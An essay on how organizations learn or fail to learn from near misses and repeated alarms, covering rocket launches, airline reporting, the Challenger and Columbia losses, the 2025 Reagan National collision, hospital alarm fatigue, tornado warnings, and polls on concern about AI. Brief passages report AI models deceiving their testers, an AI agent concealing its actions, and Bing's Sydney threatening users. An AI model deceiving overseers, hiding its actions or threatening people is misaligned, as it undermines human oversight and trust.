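The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument about whole societies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). A society that forbids every new technology until somebody proves it safe never makes the small mistakes that would show how to make it safer. Wildavsky was partly answering the philosopher Robert Goodin, who thought trial and error was suitable only where errors are small and people can recognize and correct them immediately. The dispute over iterative deployment is much the same, because nobody can respond quickly to an AI agent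 that conceals its actions, however small the harm.

### Rocket launches and airlines

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai looked for this kind of learning in more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they found that organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again. After a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, about 70% of the lessons from failure and 4% of those from success would remain after three years.

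Less encouragingly, the organizations in the study learned little from near misses and minor failures. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen nevertheless advises companies to learn from smaller and cheaper mistakes. The advice is sensible, but the rocket launchers had mostly not managed to follow it.

Airlines did somewhat better. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger. This matches the difference found in laboratory studies between near misses that people see as disasters that almost happened and those they see as disasters that simply did not happen.

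An airline's response also depends on how frightening an event looks, which may have little to do with how close it came to disaster. An engine fire alarms everyone aboard even if the crew puts it out easily, while a misread altitude may pass without comment even if the plane cleared a hill by only a few hundred feet.

### A flaw in the statistics

Studies of this kind may find learning where there is none. Researchers often estimate the chance that the next attempt will fail from running totals of past successes and past failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tested this method on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning took place. Yet the method indicated that past failures made another failure less likely and past successes made one more likely, and both results were statistically significant.

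To see why, take all the attempts that come after exactly two failures. All but the last succeed, because a third failure puts the next attempt into a new group. The group's only failure therefore comes after its longest run of successes, which makes success seem to raise the risk of failure. The same thing happens in nearly every group. Since the true risk never rises, the method's estimates offset this apparent rise with a drop in risk after each failure. The usual significance tests also assume that data settle around an average, which running totals do not do, so too many chance results appear significant.

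Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's work among the studies that used similar models. The bias would produce the pattern that study reported, in which organizations learn from failure and grow complacent after success. The figures of 89% and 34% come from an extension of the same kind of model, so they are doubtful too. The airline result is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a bias that made past events look instructive would not easily explain why only the frightening near misses looked that way.

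Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States. Under the usual method, transplant centers appeared to learn from their patients' deaths, but the apparent effect was about twice as large when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They next used records of more than 111,000 transplants to check whether a death within a day of surgery made such a death less likely after the center's next transplant, and found that, if anything, it made one more likely.

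The surgeons may still have learned something. Two deaths in a row may have a common cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff, and a center that took six months to change its procedures would not show a benefit in the next few operations. Bennett and Snyder say only that the earlier results need caution. When the journal Strategy Science (2026) gave the paper an award, its committee remarked that close studies of a few organizations may be more informative here than large samples.

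Bennett and Snyder quote a finding by the management scholar Amy Edmondson. Executives told her that only about 2% to 5% of the failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. Many failures therefore go unreported.

### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

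The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots are more likely to admit mistakes to an agency that cannot take away their licenses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explains the procedure in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Specialists read each report and immediately alert the people responsible if it describes a critical hazard. They combine reports of the same event, remove the names and put the result in a public database. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone.

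Many airlines also run their own reporting program. A committee of managers, union representatives and regulators reviews each report, and the airline cannot discipline an employee based on a report the committee has accepted. The committee does not accept reports that involve crime, drugs, gross negligence or deliberate falsehood. Employers would have less reason to take part without that limit.

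These programs work because people risk little by reporting an incident and pilots at every airline can use what one crew has learned. But they cannot show how often incidents happen. In the years before the 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, pilots there filed about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters, while radar recorded about 390 encounters a month in which an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

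### O-rings before *Challenger*

A lack of reports does not explain the Space Shuttle Challenger accident. After each flight, NASA recovered the two booster rockets from the sea and examined them. The boosters were built in segments. Two rubber O-rings at each joint, a main one and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping. The rings were about 0.28 inches thick, and in the original design the gas was not supposed to touch them.

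| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, suspected holes in the protective putty and began to test how workers applied it |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded main rings in two joints | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed |
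| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past main rings in two joints | Thiokol reported that cold made this more likely but called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | A main ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas eroded the backup ring | NASA imposed a formal bar to launch, then waived it for every later flight |

On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest earlier flight. NASA officials challenged the evidence. Soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so the flights with O-ring damage showed no clear link with cold.

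The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights to the comparison. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damaged rings, but all four flights at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. The engineers had the records for this calculation, but they had looked only at the flights with damage. Thiokol's managers withdrew the company's objection that night, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

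The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" to explain this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Vaughan found that the same sequence occurred repeatedly. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged that the risk had grown, studied it, and officially accepted it, and the Shuttle flew. Each acceptance became the starting point for the next. The standard moved from no erosion, to erosion within a calculated limit, to erosion beyond that limit as long as the backup ring held. On Vaughan's account, people came to accept these risks by following the rules for handling anomalies, without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives.

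Vaughan's account may make the acceptance sound more general than it was. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failure of the joint could kill a crew. Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch the night before, but managers overruled them after a senior manager told one of the engineers' superiors to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. These engineers seem to have still seen the danger. Vaughan can reply that they had approved earlier flights with damaged rings, which weakened their case when they finally objected. Probably some people had stopped seeing the danger, and others saw it but were overruled.

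Hindsight is another problem, because every complex machine has anomalies and engineers who accept one are accused of "deviance" mainly when it later kills somebody. A fairer test is whether they relaxed the standard because they understood the fault or because nothing bad had happened yet. The decision to keep flying with the O-rings fails this test, since flights continued after the damage of April 1985 went well beyond the calculated maximum. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also objected to the idea that a ring eroded a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

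### Foam before *Columbia*

NASA redesigned the joint after *Challenger*, and the new one held on every later flight. But the organization treated a different fault in much the same way. Under the Shuttle's design rules, nothing was supposed to strike the spacecraft during launch. Debris damaged it on the first flight, in 1981, and NASA replaced more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. Foam insulation kept coming off the external fuel tank. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* found evidence of this on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures.

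Large pieces of foam fell from one part of the tank in 1983, in 1990, twice in 1992 and in 1994, and each time the crew came home. NASA gradually came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002, another large piece came off during the launch of *Atlantis* and dented one of the boosters. Managers did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, and they let the next two missions fly before engineers had finished analyzing it. The foam behaved the same way on *Atlantis* as it did on *Columbia*, but *Atlantis* returned safely. strategy+business contrasts the minimal inquiry that followed with the one after *Columbia*, whose investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews.

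*Columbia* was the second of those missions. On January 16, 2003, foam struck its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused. Psych Safety's *Strategies for Learning from Failure* describes how hard it was for engineers to raise anything less than a rock-solid concern, so whether the wing was safe remained an open question for 16 days, until the spacecraft broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died. The investigating board observed that NASA had reversed its usual burden of proof. Engineers had to show that the wing was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures.

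Months later, investigators fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have run this test at any time in the previous twenty years. Earlier flights had landed safely only because foam had not yet hit the wrong place hard enough, but those landings had made the test seem unnecessary.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter had been following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac River with a ceiling of 200 feet. Airliners approaching runway 33 crossed above that path. A helicopter flying at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet beneath them, or closer if it strayed over the water. The two aircraft collided at about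 278 feet.

There had been many near misses. According to the NTSB, the airport handled 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, or about one for every 62 takeoffs and landings, an airliner and a helicopter came within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters may have been harmless, because controllers can let aircraft pass closer together when a pilot can see the other aircraft and promises to avoid it. But on 85 occasions, or about one for every 11,000 takeoffs and landings, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

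None of those 85 encounters ended in a collision, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each had independently carried a 3.5% risk of collision, all 85 would still have ended safely about one time in twenty. At 2.2 such encounters a month, that risk would mean a collision about every 13 months, so the record could not rule out a danger that nobody would have accepted.

Part of the explanation is that the information was scattered:

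| Organization | What it had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The FAA's air traffic service | Radar data and reports from controllers, with some from pilots | A standard definition of "too close" |
| PSA Airlines, which flew the airliner | Its own pilots' reports and collision alerts | The FAA's radar data on close encounters |
| The Army | Almost no safety data from its helicopters | Flight monitoring, and any reports from its pilots of near collisions in the area |
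| Other helicopter operators | Their own experience | Routine notice when their helicopters set off an airliner's collision alarm |

The FAA had enough information to see the danger. An automated system flagged 874 risky encounters around Reagan National between June 2022 and May 2025, but the FAA's reviewers, who mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision. A comparison with other airports was also reassuring, because onboard equipment had ordered pilots near Reagan National to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. But the equipment suppresses those orders below 900 feet to avoid needless alarms, so the comparison left out the most dangerous place, Route 4, where helicopters were passing beneath airliners at a much lower height.

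The Army's lack of monitoring also mattered. Of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4 in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 went above the altitude ceiling at least once, and nobody in the Army was in a position to notice. Three pilots from the battalion involved told investigators they had assumed the ceiling kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to do that.

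Some controllers at the airport did give a warning. In 2013, after a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the river. Members recalled no formal answer, though one remembered hearing that the route had to stay for government security reasons. The group raised the idea again in later years, then asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the collision later happened. The FAA's chart office refused because, under its rules, "hotspot" applied to movements on the ground.

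Controllers adapted to the traffic instead. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) describes how a "make it work" attitude became routine in the tower. Supervisors often had one controller handle both helicopters and airliners, and in 2023 the tower dropped its requirement to record when and why they did so. Some FAA staff told investigators they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. On the night of the collision, one controller was doing both jobs, although enough staff were on duty to divide them. The helicopter's instructor had twice said he could see the airliner, and relying on such reports had worked so often that the controller had little reason to doubt them.

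The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision and removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts 44 days later. The controllers had first asked the agency to move the route about twelve years earlier.

### Conditions for learning

These histories suggest what improvement after a near miss depends on, but they cannot show how often it happens, because people investigate disasters much more thoroughly than faults that an organization quietly corrected.

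An organization needs a safety standard that it doesn't loosen just because no accident has happened. NASA had standards for the O-rings and for debris, but replaced both with whatever the Shuttle had already survived. The FAA had no standard for when two aircraft were too close, and a manager responsible for reviewing encounters acknowledged that two reviewers might disagree about whether a collision had been possible. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of every encounter that meets it.

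Someone outside the organization should apply the standard. NASA's managers judged whether their own launches could go ahead, and the FAA judged complaints about its own route. The NTSB, which had no schedule to protect, called the risk on Route 4 intolerable within six weeks of starting work. But it started only after the crash, and it can recommend changes but not order them. In July, Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. Congress had not finished a bill by then.

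Pooling data lets one organization learn from another's near misses, as TWA might have learned from United's. One helicopter operator near Washington changed its procedures after discovering that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' alarms. But shared data are of little use if nobody has to act on them. NASA already had nearly all the evidence about its boosters and foam, and it kept flying the shuttle.

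Finally, people have to know what caused the near miss. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, note that the good evidence of organizations learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes fairly clear, and that it is much less certain that organizations learn when failures are common and their causes obscure. Once they knew the cause, the FAA could remove a route from a chart and NASA could redesign a joint. AI developers could agree to fixed standards, outside investigators and shared incident records whenever they chose, but they often can't determine what caused a near miss.

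## Field studies of repeated alarms in hospitals and weather

A hospital bedside monitor sounds an alarm when the patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Nurses hear many of these alarms, and few of them matter. Because researchers can film the nurses and time their responses, hospitals provide some of the most direct measurements of alarm fatigue.

### How few alarms matter

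Alarm counts vary widely, probably because studies differ in which devices they include. In intensive care, *Interventions to address alarm fatigue of critical care nurses* (Stirner, Rester and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 150 to 350 alarms per patient per day, whereas *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) gives about 820 for adults. Children's wards have 42 to 155 alarms per monitored patient per day, according to *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*.

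An alarm is *actionable* if a clinician needs to act on it. On children's wards, only 0.5% to 1% of alarms are actionable. The share is higher in intensive care, but still below 23% according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025). A non-actionable alarm can still be accurate. For example, a child's heart rate may pass the limit for a few seconds and then return to normal.

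### Response times on film

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They put up to six cameras in each room, and reviewers judged every alarm. On the general ward, 87% of the heart-rate alarms were accurate, but none of them required action.

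The researchers then looked at alarms that might have been critical and that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They measured the time until the nurse came in or looked through a door or window, and compared it with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. Their statistical model gave these typical response times:

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
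|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These estimates do not show how uneven the ward's raw response times were. After 80 or more useless alarms, nurses still responded to half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the group with the fewest useless alarms. But a quarter of their responses took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes in that group. Nurses seem to have left certain alarms alone rather than responding more slowly to all of them, although only 58 alarms came after that many useless ones.

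The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were. A nurse who had just found a loose sensor would also have had good reason to ignore that patient's next alarm.

A later study of 100 children and 38 nurses at the same hospital was more reassuring. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses often took several minutes to respond, but averaged less than a minute when an alarm was actionable. HealthDay reports that slow responses endangered none of the children, and quotes Bonafide saying of the nurses that "their intuition was correct".

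Only about 55 of the study's roughly 11,000 alarms (0.5%) were actionable. If nurses dangerously neglected one actionable alarm in 50, a sample of 55 would still contain no such case about a third of the time. The study shows that nurses are good at telling which alarms matter, but it could easily have missed a rare and fatal mistake.

### Three causes of a slow response

*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of alarm fatigue. Most descriptions combine sensory overload, emotional strain, and a weaker response to alarms, and some add distrust of the equipment. Researchers measured it most often with questionnaires, but six studies observed staff directly, for example by timing their responses. The term can therefore cover three different causes, each of which needs a different remedy.

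The first is learning that alarms are unreliable. If one ward alarm in a hundred needs action, a nurse who goes to the bed every time makes 99 wasted trips for each useful one and neglects other patients. A slow response may then be the right decision. In psychology experiments that Bonafide and colleagues cite, people quickly learned to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many were false.

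The remedy for learned distrust is to make the alarms more informative. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that two-thirds of the lower-priority oxygen alarms in one newborn unit stopped without anyone silencing them. A short delay before the alarm sounds would remove many of these, but it would also report real emergencies a little later. Telling nurses to be more vigilant would do little, because they are already responding sensibly to what they know.

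*Habituation* is a weakening of people's reaction to a signal as it becomes familiar, regardless of what the signal means. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. A habituated nurse might overlook even an alarm that was always right, and the remedy would be to change the signal or keep a distinctive one for rare emergencies. Michels and colleagues describe a laboratory test of alarms shown as patterns of light in a head-mounted display. If nurses had instead learned to distrust the alarms, a new signal would not help for long, because they would soon find it just as unreliable.

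The evidence for habituation in hospitals is mixed. In the second Philadelphia study, nurses became a little slower with every hour of their shift, but they may just have been tired. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses in Germany and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. The sample was small, and people may not be able to report that they have stopped noticing something.

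Nurses can be overloaded even if every alarm is genuine. A nurse with four monitored children, each producing 155 alarms a day, would hear one about every two minutes and twenty seconds. If each took three minutes to check, the nurse could never catch up. More staff would help, and so would attention to the few patients who produce most of the alarms, who make up between 9% and 25% of patients on ordinary wards. Nurses in Philadelphia who had only one patient responded faster, as expected if overload slows responses.

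Nurses' quick responses to actionable alarms suggest that learning explains much of the delay, since habituated or overloaded nurses should be slow to respond to those alarms too. The cause of a delay also matters outside hospitals, because a government office that ignores its fortieth report of an AI incident may be understaffed rather than complacent.

### What happens after hospitals cut alarms

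Hospitals can remove most of their alarms without obvious harm to patients. Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, summarizes a study by Yang and colleagues of rules that let some alarms sound only when further conditions were met. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell by 75% in a children's intensive care unit and 82% in another unit, and most of the reduction lasted two years. Patients did not need urgent care more often afterwards. In another children's hospital, Pater and colleagues reduced alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) reports that nurses were more satisfied and responded faster, while emergency calls and transfers to intensive care did not change.

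These results suggest that nobody needed the alarms the hospitals removed. They are weaker evidence that alarm fatigue had been hurting patients. If nurses had been missing many emergencies because of the noise, patients should have done better once it stopped, although emergency calls and transfers measure that only crudely.

Most other trials are weaker. Stirner and colleagues found 17 studies of ways to reduce alarm fatigue in intensive care, and only one assigned nurses to groups at random. Twelve reported an improvement, but the reduction was statistically significant in only three. About half of the 17 measured related factors, such as the number of alarms, instead of alarm fatigue itself. One study that measured responses, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, found that nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received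 a manual and 46.9% afterwards.

A moderate cut in alarms may do little to reduce alarm fatigue. MedTech Intelligence describes an early study in which nurses still had alarm fatigue after a 25% reduction. This may be because so few of the remaining alarms are actionable. If one alarm in 100 is actionable and a hospital removes 25 useless ones, one in 75 is actionable, a change a nurse would hardly notice. Even after a 75% cut, 24 of every 25 alarms would need no action.

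### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. It uses two measures of accuracy:

- The *false-alarm ratio* is the number of false alarms divided by the number of warnings.
- The *probability of detection* is the number of tornadoes that forecasters warned of divided by the number that occurred.

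About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters could lower that figure by warning only when the signs are strong, but they would then miss more tornadoes. Suppose a region has 400 storms in a season:

| Signs on radar | Storms | Storms that produce a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 20 |
| Moderate | 80 | 12 |
| Weak | 280 | 8 |

If forecasters warn of every storm with strong or moderate signs, they issue 120 warnings and catch 32 of the 40 tornadoes. The false-alarm ratio is 88/120, or 73%. If they warn only when the signs are strong, the ratio falls to 50%, but they miss 20 tornadoes instead of 8.

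The stricter policy protects more people only if they are much more likely to take shelter when warnings are rarer. If half of them take shelter under the first policy, 80% would have to do so under the stricter one to protect as many people, because 0.5 × 32 and 0.8 × 20 both equal 16. This assumes that all the tornadoes are equally dangerous and that nobody shelters without a warning. Better radar could improve both measures at once, which a stricter threshold cannot do.

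Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used American casualty records from 1986 to 2004 to test whether false alarms lead to more deaths and injuries. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter also concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Their data did not include how people responded to warnings, so the study is only indirect evidence that false alarms make people complacent.

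*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 households, conducted within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a 10-point scale, where 1 meant "never", although more than half of all warnings were false in most of these areas. The actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, but the study estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

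People may learn from experience without being able to quantify it, as the nurses seem to. Or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way the researchers did not measure. Only 11% of sampled households responded, so the result needs confirmation.

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not confirm this. It surveyed about 4,100 people in the southeastern United States. On average, participants guessed that 39% of local warnings were false; the true figure was about 87%. The actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether participants had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter notice when nothing happens. After a false alarm, 58% expected to be more likely to heed the next warning, and 38% expected to second-guess it.

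However, this study would have had trouble detecting a modest effect because its ratios were noisy. The average participant's county had only about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, and a county with 12 warnings and a long-run ratio of 87% would record 100% nearly one time in five by chance. People's predictions of their own behavior are also not strong evidence.

False alarms therefore probably weaken the response to tornado warnings somewhat, but nothing in these studies suggests that people stop heeding them. Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and colleagues, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the Weather Service. Since 2012 the service has emphasized avoiding false alarms more, and the share of tornadoes it detects has fallen along with the false-alarm ratio. The service can judge whether each warning was right because every tornado warning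 has a stated end, whereas a warning about AI may remain open for years.

### When unusual weather stops being news

Temperatures can change for decades without any alarm. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 to estimate how quickly people get used to these changes (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019).

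The researchers counted posts containing weather words in each county and week, and compared each week's temperature with the local average for that week in 1981–1990. Because only some counties had recently had several unusually warm or cold years at that time of year, the researchers could see whether the same departure from the old average attracted less comment where people had already experienced it. They adjusted for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

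At first, people posted more about unusually cold weather in cold seasons and unusually hot weather in hot, humid ones. After about five years of the same unusual cold, they stopped remarking on it. Comments on heat faded faster, though that estimate is less precise. People seem to judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier and to give the most recent of those years the most weight.

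A baseline this recent can hide a large change. If the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare this year with about four years ago, the difference they notice levels off at about 0.2°C, as in the moving-baseline formula, even after 40 years, when the climate is 2°C warmer. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimate to a high-emissions forecast for this century and found that, on average, 26% of years would still seem cooler than normal.

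People may stop remarking on the weather because they have adapted to it, for instance by buying air conditioners, or because they have nothing new to say about it, even though it still bothers them. To test for adaptation, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped talking about weather that still made them unhappy.

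This leaves open whether they had become less worried about the climate. According to Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures*, the study does not establish that remarking less on the temperature changes what people think about climate change, and those beliefs also depend on politics and on what people think scientists agree about. In an analysis they treat as preliminary, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how unusual local temperatures were compared with the recent baseline, even after they accounted for warming since the 1980s. They add that storms, floods and fires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

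It is also unclear whether adjustment depends on the length of time or the number of repetitions. January comes only once a year, so five years of cold Januaries are also only five repetitions. If people need years to adjust, an eighteen-month rise in AI capability would be over before they got used to it. But if they need about five repetitions, five model releases might be enough, and companies could make those in little more than a year.

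## Surveys on whether repeated warnings about AI have dulled concern

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed the idea. Yudkowsky and Soares named a general pattern after this episode. According to *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and other people correctly dismiss it because the technology is still too weak. The alarm is then hard to raise again once the technology has improved enough to justify it, because people have learned not to take it seriously.

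Nurses slow down after dozens of useless alarms, but on this account one premature alarm may be enough to discredit a subject. Yudkowsky and Soares think this has already happened with deception by AI systems. They point out that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude lied to the researchers testing them. They grant that these systems were no threat, and that nobody knows whether the deception was more than role-play. But they complain that people used to say such events would alarm them, then did nothing when they happened.

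The essayist Gwern makes the related point in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than an event they can observe, so one person may see a warning shot where another sees a minor bug. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Sydney plainly could not carry out its threats, so people found them funny, set them to music and soon got used to them. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot are therefore promising only to worry once something convinces them. The promise would mean more if they wrote down in advance which event would change their minds.

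If the Lemoine effect applies to public opinion, concern about AI should have fallen after the early warnings and not recovered after later ones.

### Warnings from 2019 to 2026

The best-known warnings about AI came from very different people. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized two of them, the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023 and *The MisAnthropic Statement* in 2026.

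| Date | Who gave the warning | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI, about its own model GPT-2 | Caution in releasing models that people could misuse |
| June 2022 | Blake Lemoine | That Google get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it |
| March 2023 | The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and thousands of others | A pause of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4 |
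| May 2023 | Leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies | That the world give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and many others | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
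| November 2026 | The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and over 1,000 others | That people reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" |

The first two warnings were about existing systems, so people could soon check them, while the 2023 and 2025 statements were mainly about stronger systems that nobody had built.

The targets of these warnings have changed too. Four of Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the May 2023 statement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). On November 18, 2026, the same organizers, the Center for AI Safety, published a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Anthropic first sold shares to the public the next day and raised more than $81 billion,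 as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The sale doesn't show that investors had stopped listening to warnings, since an investor could agree with the whole statement and still expect the shares to rise.

### Polls that repeat the same question

Four polling organizations have each repeated a question about AI in several surveys of Americans. Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), and Quinnipiac University asked about harm in people's own daily lives (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). YouGov (2026) asked about the possibility that AI will end the human race, which is the subject of the gravest warnings.

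| Pollster | Answer | Earliest | In between | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021) | 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race | 46% (April 2023) | 36% (late 2024) | 45% (spring 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

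In the three survey series that go back to 2023, concern was about as high in 2026 as in 2023, though in two of them it had fallen in between. YouGov's figure dropped from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November and, as MarketingProfs reports, to 36% at the end of 2024. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% by June, according to YouGov (2025).

The fall after the 2023 letters fits the Lemoine effect, although people may simply have moved on to other news. The recovery counts against the theory, at least as a claim about the public. The nine-point rise since late 2024 is larger than the roughly five or six points that sampling error can normally produce between two samples of this size. Comparisons with April 2023 are less secure, because YouGov asked only three questions then, whereas the 2026 survey was much longer and had people rate their concern about ten other possible results of AI before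 this question.

People are also still willing to make claims like Lemoine's. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 7% of Americans said that some AI systems were already conscious, and another 33% said that AI systems would definitely or probably become conscious.

In Pew's surveys, the overall share of adults more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but the trend differs by age. The share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, and fell with every survey among those aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 56%, 52% and 47%. The older group's decline is consistent with dulled concern, but it may also have happened because those people found AI useful. The rise among younger adults may have little to do with warnings of catastrophe, since the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also grew, from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026.

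Concern has also become partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The same warnings reached both groups, so repetition alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried.

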